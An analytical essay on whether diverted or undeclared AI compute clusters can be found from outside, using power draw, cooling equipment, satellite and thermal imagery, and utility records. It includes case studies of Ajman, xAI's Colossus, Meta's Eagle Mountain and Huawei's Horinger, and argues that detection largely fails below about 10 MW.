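# Cluster scale and the physical detectability of diverted compute

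## Units, scales and what it means to detect a cluster

Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A large cluster of AI chips therefore needs heavy power lines and cooling plant, and outsiders can look for both. How easily outsiders can find a cluster depends on how many chips it has. A server with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips is 36 cm high and 90 cm deep, weighs 130 kg and draws at most 10.2 kW, according to NVIDIA's installation guide, *Planning a Data Center Deployment*. A campus with 100,000 of these chips needs about 150 MW for its computing equipment, compared with 30 MW for El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at an American national laboratory (Patel and Nishball, 2024, *100,000 H100 Clusters*).

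*Diverted compute* means AI chips whose use, owner or location no longer matches their license or declaration, or that nobody declared. Export-control officers look for it to check whether chips sold under license have stayed with the buyer. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Staff of its Blue Lantern program already check defense exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI hardware. Parties to any future treaty limiting AI computing would also want to find chips that a rival had not declared.

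Open-source researchers also search for data centers, mostly to follow the industry's growth. Epoch AI, a research organization, has used satellite images, building permits and company statements to list 96 AI data centers. Its *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, is another example of this work.

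### Chips, servers and units

An *AI chip* is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI models require an enormous number of simple calculations, which suits parallel hardware. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon design their own. A *server*, or node, combines several AI chips with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers sit in *racks*, metal frames about two meters tall. NVIDIA recommends four H100 servers per rack, for a total of 40.8 kW. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, NVIDIA's newer NVL72 rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kW, compared with the 10 kW per rack common in data centers without AI. A *cluster* is a group of servers on a fast network that can work on one job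 together.

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Total FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed. An *H100-equivalent* (H100e) is a unit of speed equal to the peak rate of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The size of a mixed data center in H100e is the sum of its chips' peak speeds divided by that number. The result does not depend on the network between the chips, so 12,500 eight-chip servers in separate cellars have the same size in H100e as one campus with the same 100,000 chips.

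*Pre-training* is the first and usually largest stage of making a model. The computer feeds general data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) and repeats. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on an existing model, usually with a small fraction of the compute, and *inference* is running a finished model to get outputs. Patel and Nishball estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They calculate that 100,000 H100s running at roughly a third of peak speed could repeat it in four days. Eight H100s at the same efficiency would take about 120 years, but they can answer a question within seconds if the finished model fits in their memory.

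### How much power 100,000 H100s draw

*IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. The whole site draws more, because chillers, pumps and fans also use electricity and power conversion loses some. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment. For peak load, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

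Published figures for 100,000 H100s mostly run from about 100 to 150 MW, and much of the spread comes from which equipment is counted. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives two figures, the lower of which is 70 MW and counts only the chips, at 700 W each. Patel and Nishball add about 575 W per chip for the rest of the server. That makes 1,275 W per chip, which matches NVIDIA's 10.2 kW for an eight-chip server, and 127.5 MW for the cluster. Storage, switches and other equipment add roughly a tenth, bringing the sum to about 140 MW. Patel and Nishball nevertheless state the total as about 150 MW, and Teague and colleagues adopt that figure.

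The 150 MW figure for IT power excludes cooling. Using Epoch AI's ratios, a site with that much IT power would need 180 to 210 MW in total. Patel and Nishball estimate yearly consumption at 1.59 terawatt-hours, which equals a steady 180 MW and so presumably includes the overhead.

The 100 MW figure is closer to what servers use in practice. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered one eight-H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a language model. Even with its chips close to full use, the server drew at most about 8.4 kW, 18 percent below its rating. Newkirk and colleagues then combined such readings with power logs from runs on several servers and found that demanding work drew on average no more than 76 percent of the rating. That is 7.8 kW per server, or 97 MW for 12,500 servers.

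NVIDIA's guide gives 10.2 kW as both the expected average and the expected peak. The measurements are better for predicting electricity meter readings, but the site's builder has to install enough equipment to support the rated power. Counting cooling units in a satellite image therefore gives an estimate of capacity. Actual consumption is probably lower, since Epoch AI puts the average at 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

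In the table, the lower power figure is based on the measured average and the higher one on the rating. Except for the single server, the higher figure also includes Epoch AI's allowance of 14 percent for networking and other equipment. The rows describe actual H100s; newer chips need less power per H100e.

| H100e | IT power | Physical size | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8–10 kW | One server | Running a model; fine-tuning |
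| 100 | 100–150 kW | Three or four racks; fits in a 12-meter container | Serving a model to an organization; fine-tuning larger models |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | About 40 racks in one hall | Research; pre-training of smaller models |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | A building of about 2,000 square meters, with large cooling plant | Pre-training on the scale of GPT-4 |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | A campus, or one very large building | Pre-training of the leading models that followed |

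NVIDIA's parts list for a cluster of 1,016 H100s adds up to a peak power draw of 1.44 MW, which agrees with the third row. GPT-4 belongs in the fourth row because the 20,000 older A100 chips that trained it were together about as fast as 6,300 H100s.

The last row is no longer the top of the scale. Leading data centers held about 100,000 H100e in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late 2026 the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, held 1.1 million. Patel and Nishball also wrote in 2024 that no single building could take a new load of 150 MW. Each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, now has a capacity of about 147 MW, including overhead.

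Treaty proposals set their thresholds at very different cluster sizes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four. A draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, or two servers. Anthony Aguirre's proposal of the same year would forbid only systems above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 50,000 H100s at the 8-bit rate. A search method that works for one of these rules may be useless for the other.

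### What a searcher can establish

To find a diverted cluster and know what it is for, a searcher has to establish four separate facts: that a facility exists, that it holds AI chips, that the chips are diverted, and what they are running. People often take evidence for one of these as evidence for the next.

Satellite images are good evidence that an AI data center exists. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Electricity records are weaker evidence of what is inside, because a large, steady load may belong to a smelter, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, by a government count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Even at sites it has located, Epoch AI often has to infer the type of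 chip by assuming that the owner installed what it had bought about a quarter earlier. This is reasonable for a well-known cloud company but impossible for an unknown owner with no recorded purchases.

Diversion is even harder to detect, because a diverted H100 gives off exactly as much heat as a lawful one. The difference is in the paperwork, so the evidence has to come from customs data, sales records, inspections or informants. A chip can become diverted without moving, for example if the owner of a licensed data center rents it to a customer whom the license excludes. A company may also keep a building full of chips secret even though it bought them and uses them lawfully. Epoch AI notes that who rents a given data center is often secret, but this secrecy is not evidence of anything illegal. Teague and colleagues use "dark compute" to mean undeclared facilities that a state might use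 to evade an agreement. The term does not cover smuggled chips in an openly operated data center.

A verifier might study fluctuations in a site's power draw to learn what its chips are running. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this as a swing about once a second, with the draw falling by about 30 percent during each pause, and tests whether a meter on the whole site could detect it. Newkirk and colleagues also saw characteristic fluctuations when language models trained on real hardware, which gives the idea some support. But the test used simulated data, and its false-alarm rate holds only if a real facility without training behaves like the simulated one. Operators may also smooth their power draw to protect the grid, which would weaken the signal even if they did not intend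 to conceal anything. A successful detection would show that somebody is training a model, which is not in itself an offense.

Research on treaties divides the problem in much the same way. Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. Baker and colleagues ask whether owners' declared uses are accurate, whether the known data centers are fully accounted for, and whether anyone has hidden others. They conclude that states could eventually verify all this, given enough research and development, but their conclusion is about thousands of chips in use for months and cannot be applied to a few servers.

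### Errors, base rates and the detection floor

A *false positive* is an alarm about a site with no diverted compute, and a *false negative* is a failure to notice a site that has some. A false negative can occur even when nobody is trying to hide anything. For example, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, so a search for fans alone would miss it.

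How much an alarm is worth depends on the *base rate*, the share of guilty sites among all the candidates searched. Call the base rate *b*, the chance that the test catches a guilty site *s*, and the chance that it flags an innocent one *f*. The share of alarms that are correct is then

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Koopmanschap and Barten give rough counts of candidate sites, mostly from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The survey estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW load also resembles that of ordinary businesses that use refrigeration or run around the clock, and the United States has millions of these.

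Suppose, for illustration, that ten hidden sites exist and that a test detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of other sites. Among 1,000 candidates, it produces nine correct alarms and about ten false ones, which inspectors could follow up in a season. Among 20,000 candidates, the false alarms rise to 200. Among a million, they reach 10,000, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. A second test of the same quality would cut those 10,000 to about 100 and miss one more hidden site, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

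The *detection floor* is the facility size below which a given method can no longer distinguish a data center from ordinary buildings. One published estimate puts it at about 10 MW for satellite images. A vibration sensor at the fence might detect a far smaller facility, but someone would first have to know which site to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten use a related term, the "enforcement breaking point", for the threshold at which a policy stops working. Their estimates for each method initially assume no concealment, which would raise the detection floor.

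The literature divides into four views on how high the floor is and how much it matters. One view, encouraged by the success of open-source searches, is that large clusters cannot stay hidden because their buildings, power supply and permits reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this for most undisguised large sites, but argue that detection soon becomes infeasible below the floor. Teague and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a determined state could hide even a large cluster, more plausibly underground or disguised as an industrial site than on the seabed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret buildings.

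## The view that large clusters cannot be hidden

The argument for this view begins with heat. Because energy is conserved, a cluster running at 150 MW of IT power gives off 150 MW of heat. Its owner can choose where to release the heat, but can reduce it only by running fewer chips or running them more slowly.

AI data centers also produce this heat in very little space. An NVL72 rack gives off 100 kW or more from about half a square meter of floor. Fans and air conditioners can cool the racks of an ordinary data center, but air cannot carry heat away from an NVL72 rack fast enough. As Epoch AI explains, operators therefore pump a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant leaves the rack and passes its heat to water, which flows out of the computer hall. The heat then usually goes through either an air-cooled or a water-cooled chiller. An air-cooled chiller, essentially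 a huge refrigerator with fans on top, moves it to the outside air. A water-cooled chiller passes it to a second loop of water that runs through a cooling tower, where evaporation removes it. Operators could also release the hot water into a river, but this can harm wildlife and American law regulates it.

Both of the usual routes end outdoors, and at this scale the equipment is very large. Epoch AI concludes that big sites are hard to hide and that the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project is a poor one, because a project of this kind would be much harder to keep secret. It also cites the number of people involved, with about 3,000 workers on site at Abilene in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

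More efficient cooling does not remove the need for outdoor equipment, though it may change what a searcher has to look for. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* gives a rule of thumb that cooling takes 60 to 80 percent of the electricity a data center uses outside its computers, so owners have a strong reason to reduce it. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes warm-water systems that need no chillers, and liquid-cooled sites whose total power is only about 1.1 times their IT power. A site without chillers still needs outdoor units to pass the heat to the air, but they would look different, and an analyst would have to learn to recognize them.

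### What a searcher can see, and when

Large data centers take so long to build that a searcher gets many chances to notice one. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus cluster in only 122 days, which is still four months of visible work.

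The first sign of a large cluster is cleared land. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free images with ten-meter pixels, sharp enough to show clearing and, later, the outlines of buildings. At this stage the images show only that something big is being built, since a warehouse starts the same way. The foundations reveal more. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of racks will stand, and someone who learns of the site years later can still find such images in an archive.

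Substations are built late in construction, after the roof and outer walls. In the United States a substation is usually an open gray yard with transformers and steel frames. In China it is often inside a plain building with cables coming out, and in the Emirates it may be put indoors because of the heat. A substation's size roughly indicates how much power the site can draw. But a substation beside a data hall may serve other customers, and power lines may run underground. A site with its own gas turbines can also start operating before it has a full grid connection, as the developers planned at Abilene.

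Gas turbines are recognizable from above by their round exhaust stacks. They don't have to be next to the computers. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Backup diesel generators look like rows of narrow containers without fans. American owners normally need an air pollution permit for them, and the permit application gives their number and power rating. The plans for one Amazon site that serves the AI company Anthropic include 238 generators. The combined rating often matches the peak load of the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that it can be much lower, increasingly so at the largest data centers.

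The cooling plant also arrives late, and it is the most informative part of the site. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that the group concentrates on cooling because it is a good clue to power, which can then be used to estimate computing capacity and cost. An analyst can recognize most features of a large data center in images at 50 cm per pixel, but counting the small fans on an air-cooled chiller takes 30 cm or better. The fans on cooling towers are easier to count because they are fewer and much larger.

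A building's appearance is a less reliable sign that it is a data center. Part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio consists of weatherproof tents. Huawei's largest data center, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, looks like a European town with a clock tower and an arched bridge, though The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) notes that it gives off a permanent low hum.

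A site can have all these features before anyone switches it on. Analysts check whether it is running by looking for colored ghost images around the cooling fans. A satellite typically records each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each one. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* reports such ghosts on many fans at Meta's data center in Utah, along with cars parked at the entrances of two buildings, and treats the combination as strong evidence that both buildings were operating. Water vapor above a cooling tower is another good sign. These signs don't show how hard the computers are working, because a photograph does not give the speed of the fans.

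Thermal cameras detect the heat directly. In January 2026, SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026), the company claims that the image distinguishes the heat of rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and shows which parts of the campus were active. It also claims that its method works at night and that a future fleet could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. If so, a verifier could monitor a data center from its first day of operation without waiting for an image that happens to capture the fans.

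These are a vendor's claims about a site it already knew, and Lagonsin reports no comparison with the mine's electricity meter. A hot roof also does not show whether the computers underneath are mining bitcoin or running AI. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful detail from SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, but treats thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones, but this method is limited to sites where someone can fly a drone.

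### From cooling units to computing capacity

The first step in Epoch AI's method is to find data centers, usually through text such as company announcements, newspaper articles, or database entries. Sometimes the text gives only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings on it that matched an Amazon site they knew from Indiana.

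Once they have the exact location, the analysts buy a high-resolution image or order a new one. They use it to identify the type of cooling and count the cooling units and fans. They also search for permits and company documents, which may give the number of planned buildings or even the number of chips. Permits are better than images as evidence of what the owner intends, but worse as evidence of what the owner has built.

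The next step is to estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that the type of unit, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans yield a capacity. A formula turns this into IT power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling plant has to remove along with the heat from the computers. It lies between 1 and the site's PUE at peak load. The total power is the IT power multiplied by that PUE.

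The calculation is easier to follow backwards, from a known power to the number of chillers. Epoch AI puts the IT power of Eagle Mountain at 133 MW. Assume a cooling overhead of 1.1, halfway between 1 and the PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies. The heat to remove is then

133 MW × 1.1 = 146.3 MW.

Engineers rate chillers in tons of refrigeration, and one ton is 3.517 kW. The load of 146,300 kW is therefore about 41,600 tons. If we assume that one large air-cooled chiller handles 500 tons, Eagle Mountain needs 84 chillers, or 42 for each of its two buildings, not counting spares. If each has 24 fans, like the chillers at Abilene, the site has about 2,000 fans.

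The count would be very different with other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Five or six such towers could replace all 84 chillers, depending on how much heat the cooling machinery itself adds. An analyst who mistakes one type of unit for another can therefore badly misjudge a site's capacity. Epoch AI made this mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it applied its cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

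When analysts identify the type of cooling equipment correctly, their estimates seem to be good. A permit for the Omaha building lists a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry allows 3 gallons per minute for each ton of cooling-tower capacity, and each of these tons equals 4.396 kW. That works out to 211.7 MW, within 1 percent of the estimate from the fans. This confirms that Epoch AI can read a cooling tower's rated capacity from a photograph, though the computers in the building may need less cooling than that.

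Where the model could be checked only against another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, its results were 77 to 118 percent of that estimate. However, this is a lenient test because Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on these cases. Epoch AI more cautiously expects 80 percent of estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Eagle Mountain, that gives a range of 95 to 186 MW. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

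Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI based its figure of 147 MW for each building at Abilene on six sources, which gave values from 139 to 190 MW. Six sources would be much harder to find for a building whose owner publishes nothing.

Estimating chips from power adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI lists Eagle Mountain at 151,000 H100 equivalents, but this depends on its estimate that the site uses Nvidia's B300 chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to determine the number and type of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their argument, agrees that no camera can show the chips but defends broad estimates of capacity.

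### Images against announcements at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists studied two cases that provide the most direct evidence that satellite images can contradict an owner's account. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. It said construction had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground within a new perimeter.

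Khazna's next announcement, on April 21, 2025, was less accurate. It said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that the foundations were unfinished, and part of the eastern end was still bare on August 22. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company's schedule also slipped. It had first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it moved the completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026. Khazna was evidently trying to look further along than it was. Someone cheating on a treaty would want to look less far along, but the same series of images would date the construction in either case.

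The second case is Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, which held 200,000 AI chips at the time. The Federation used satellite images to estimate the site's power capacity. The local utility had published an annotated image that gave the capacities of two substations as 8 and 150 MW. A third substation was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. The cooling equipment suggested a total of 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published 300 MW but is too wide to be very informative by itself.

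xAI also committed a real violation in Memphis. In 2024 it was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines. In July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

A treaty inspector would do something similar, comparing a declared number with the number on the ground. But the photographs that exposed the violation were taken from an airplane, on a flight commissioned for the purpose. The Federation argues that a satellite image could have been enough, which is plausible because one was later used to count the 12. Even so, someone first had to suspect the site, and there had to be a limit of 15 turbines to compare the count against. Without that limit, finding 35 turbines would have shown only that xAI was using a lot of gas.

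### Horinger

China is a harder test because foreign analysts cannot count on public permits or cooperative utilities there. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study that Epoch AI published in November 2026 of Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings that differ mainly in their rooftop cooling equipment. The roofs in the West and South zones have many cooling towers and chillers. In the North zone, one building has three towers and a few small chillers, and another has no cooling equipment that the analysts could make out. They concluded that the North zone probably does not hold powerful AI chips and left it out. The inference is sensible, but it assumes the heat argument is correct, so it cannot also be evidence for that argument.

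This left four buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Moving fans, parked cars and vapor above the towers helped show when each building began operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the following history. The last two rows are forecasts.

| Date | State of the site | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins in all three zones | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | One AI building running | 42 MW | 19,000 |
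| May 2026 | Two running | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Three running | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Four running | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Five running | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The table lists four buildings at 216 MW, although their cooling could support 286 MW. The listed figure is lower because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the Horinger New Area as a whole.

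The site's electrical capacity gives some independent support for the lower number. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its result with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). With the usual overhead, 286 MW of computing equipment would need 343 to 400 MW, which is more than the substation can deliver. The 216 MW would need 259 to 302 MW, which is just within the substation's capacity. This assumes that the substation serves only these four buildings.

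The images give a fairly good estimate of Horinger's power, but its computing capacity is much less certain. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three running buildings contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on Huawei's sales and an assumed delay of four months between sale and use. Their 90 percent interval for computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Power is also a poor basis for comparing countries. Horinger uses more power than Eagle Mountain but has little more than half the estimated computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

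This is still an impressive result for a verifier. Without visiting China, the analysts dated the construction of a major AI site, distinguished its AI halls from its ordinary ones, and estimated its power. They also searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match it.

### Known sites and unknown sites

Horinger was never a secret, however. Xataka notes that Huawei itself announced the project, and the land clearing in October 2023 followed an official ceremony. Epoch AI learned from a local government notice that the fourth building had passed a completion check in September 2026. China Telecom began work on a data center in the same county in 2011, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. China did not cooperate with the study, but its companies and officials had published much of what the analysts needed.

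The other cases have the same weakness as evidence. Khazna announced Ajman in a press release. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows ground clearing at the site, but the Federation identified it only afterwards, when it knew what the clearing would become. The location of Colossus was public knowledge in Memphis. These cases show that analysts can measure a large site once they know where it is. There is little evidence that they can find one nobody has mentioned.

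The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images for verifying AI agreements, but considers them "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", because even very large data centers may look too generic to recognize unless analysts already know where to look. Automatic searches might help, but they would need a model trained on a great many images, and the Federation describes them as mostly conceptual for now.

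Epoch AI's list of sites is not enough to determine whether large clusters can be hidden, because it would not include a data center that nobody noticed. The list covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, but the rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI prioritizes the biggest sites and has yet to research many others.

Defenders of the view have two good replies. The first is that analysts have sometimes found sites they were not looking for. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centers it had not known about. So analysts can recognize data centers from above, at least in a small area where they are likely to be. The Mississippi search covered a larger area, and it succeeded even though Amazon's standard buildings lack obvious outdoor fans.

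The second reply is that large projects attract publicity because of their size. A project with thousands of workers, a new substation and hundreds of diesel generators will get into the local news whether or not the owner announces it. This is convincing for the United States, but less so for a country that controls its press and keeps permits offline. There the search would have to rely mostly on images, and it would be harder still if the government actively tried to hide the site. However, a rival state has spy satellites and intercepted communications, which Epoch AI lacks.

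A fair test would be to have analysts search a large region without any news or permits, then count how many of its data centers they find and how many factories they mistake for data centers. None of the cases above comes close to this. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that large clusters cannot be hidden rests on a sound argument from physics, good evidence on measurement, and only scattered evidence on discovery.

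Even defenders of this view apply it only to very large sites. The Federation mainly studies data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without distinctive features. Epoch AI writes that some data centers "will be so obscure" that no news, rumor or database mentions them, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity. At Eagle Mountain's ratio of computing capacity to power, a single data center of just under 100 MW could still hold about 100,000 H100e, twice the limit that Anthony Aguirre proposed for a treaty.

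## The view that detection fails below about ten megawatts

Ajman, Colossus, Eagle Mountain and Horinger are all sites of roughly 100 MW or more. Koopmanschap and Barten assess each search method against smaller data centers, of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e, to find the size at which it stops working. They conclude that if the owner makes no effort to hide, a searcher could still find most facilities of 10,000 H100e, which draw about 10 MW, but the chances drop sharply below that size.

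Koopmanschap and Barten are interested in treaties that limit AI computing. Enforcing one means keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Inspectors can watch monitored chips one by one and follow new chips from a handful of factories, so a stricter limit makes both jobs more expensive but not impossible. Finding undeclared chips gets harder as the limit falls, because the facilities that could exceed it look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to search. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this search to fail first. They consider only specialized AI chips, not the consumer GPUs in gaming computers.

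Most proposed limits on computing speed are below 10,000 H100e. Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) would require a license above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and ban anything above 10¹⁹, or about 50 and 5,000 H100s respectively at the 8-bit rate. Anthony Aguirre would require a license starting at about 500 H100s. Of the five speed limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list, only Aguirre's outright ban starts at a facility size that they think a searcher could reliably find.

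### Cooling plant at three sizes

A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into roughly 2,000 square meters and gives off 10 MW of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten expect its owner to use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. At this size the towers stand in tall rows on the ground and look different from the small units on the roofs of some commercial buildings. Cooling towers are also unusual at a building this small. In a 2018 survey, the US Energy Information Administration found them at 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters but only 3 percent of smaller ones.

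At 1,000 H100e the heat falls to 1 MW, or 284 tons of refrigeration. Manufacturers' standard designs for this load use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. The chillers are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Each can handle a few hundred tons, so one or two are enough. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same boxes. The survey found central chillers in 3 percent of American commercial buildings, and those buildings have 19 percent of the floor space.

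A facility with 100 H100e of compute fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. One commercial model has two to six air conditioners between the racks, connected to outdoor units shaped like those behind a shop. Packaged air conditioners of this kind cool 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing on the outside distinguishes such a facility, and that a drone would not help because it would show the same exterior as a satellite, only in more detail.

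The survey figures support this argument less than they seem to. Cooling towers are found at 3 percent of the smaller buildings and central chillers at 3 percent of all buildings, so rarity can't explain why one is suspicious and the other is not. The 10 MW facility is odd because it has so much cooling for its size. It needs 5 kW per square meter, while an office needs about 0.1 kW. The same comparison could work at 1 MW, since a chiller that could serve 10,000 square meters of offices would look excessive beside a shed with 40 racks. An analyst would need images sharp enough to estimate the chiller's capacity, which Epoch AI can already do at larger sites. But the comparison fails if the chips occupy one hall of a big building whose chillers suit its size, and small data centers are often in existing buildings.

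There is also reason to think that 10 MW is too optimistic. Cooling towers become economical at about that size, but owners do not have to use them. The Abilene campus has air-cooled chillers despite being far larger. A 10 MW facility could manage with about six 500-ton chillers, and a large hospital might have as many. The detection floor for such a facility may be well above 10 MW.

### Power records and other methods

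Electricity records have a different weakness, which is that other customers can have the same pattern of use as a computing cluster. Computers that work around the clock draw nearly constant power, while most offices and shops use much less at night. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 MW, but paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses and cryptocurrency mines also have loads like that. The known cryptocurrency mines in the United States average 75 MW each. At 1 MW, customers with steady loads include large hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges.

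The number of known data centers also rises quickly as size falls. Pilz and Heim's survey gave no figure for 1 MW. If the number grows by the same factor from 10 MW to 1 MW as from 1 MW to 0.1 MW, their other estimates imply about 1,800 to 6,300 worldwide.

Other businesses outnumber data centers at the bottom of the scale, though probably not by as much as Koopmanschap and Barten say. Their figure of millions in the United States comes from a table that counts buildings by floor area, not by electricity use. Two million steady loads of 100 kW would consume 1,750 TWh a year, but all American commercial customers use only about 1,500 TWh. The number of businesses that look like a 100 kW data center on an electricity meter is therefore more likely to be in the hundreds of thousands or fewer, which is still far too many to inspect.

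Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellite images and power records are independent, so using both narrows the list of candidates more than either could alone. This is plausible at 10 MW, where a chemical plant may match a data center's load but not its buildings. It is less convincing at 1 MW, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets appear in both of their lists of lookalikes. A supermarket with a lot of refrigeration has chillers on the roof and a steady load at night, so it would cause a false alarm in both searches. Infrared images may have the same problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips never stop running, but the compressors in a cold-storage warehouse also run almost constantly.

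Power records also require help from the utility. Wasil and colleagues point out that without it, a foreign verifier would have to obtain grid data through espionage or install its own measuring devices. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations.

The remaining technical methods are not much better for finding small sites. Intelligence agencies can intercept network traffic, but the distinctive traffic of AI training passes between servers inside the building. External traffic, such as downloads of data and software, is modest and irregular. Koopmanschap and Barten regard sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

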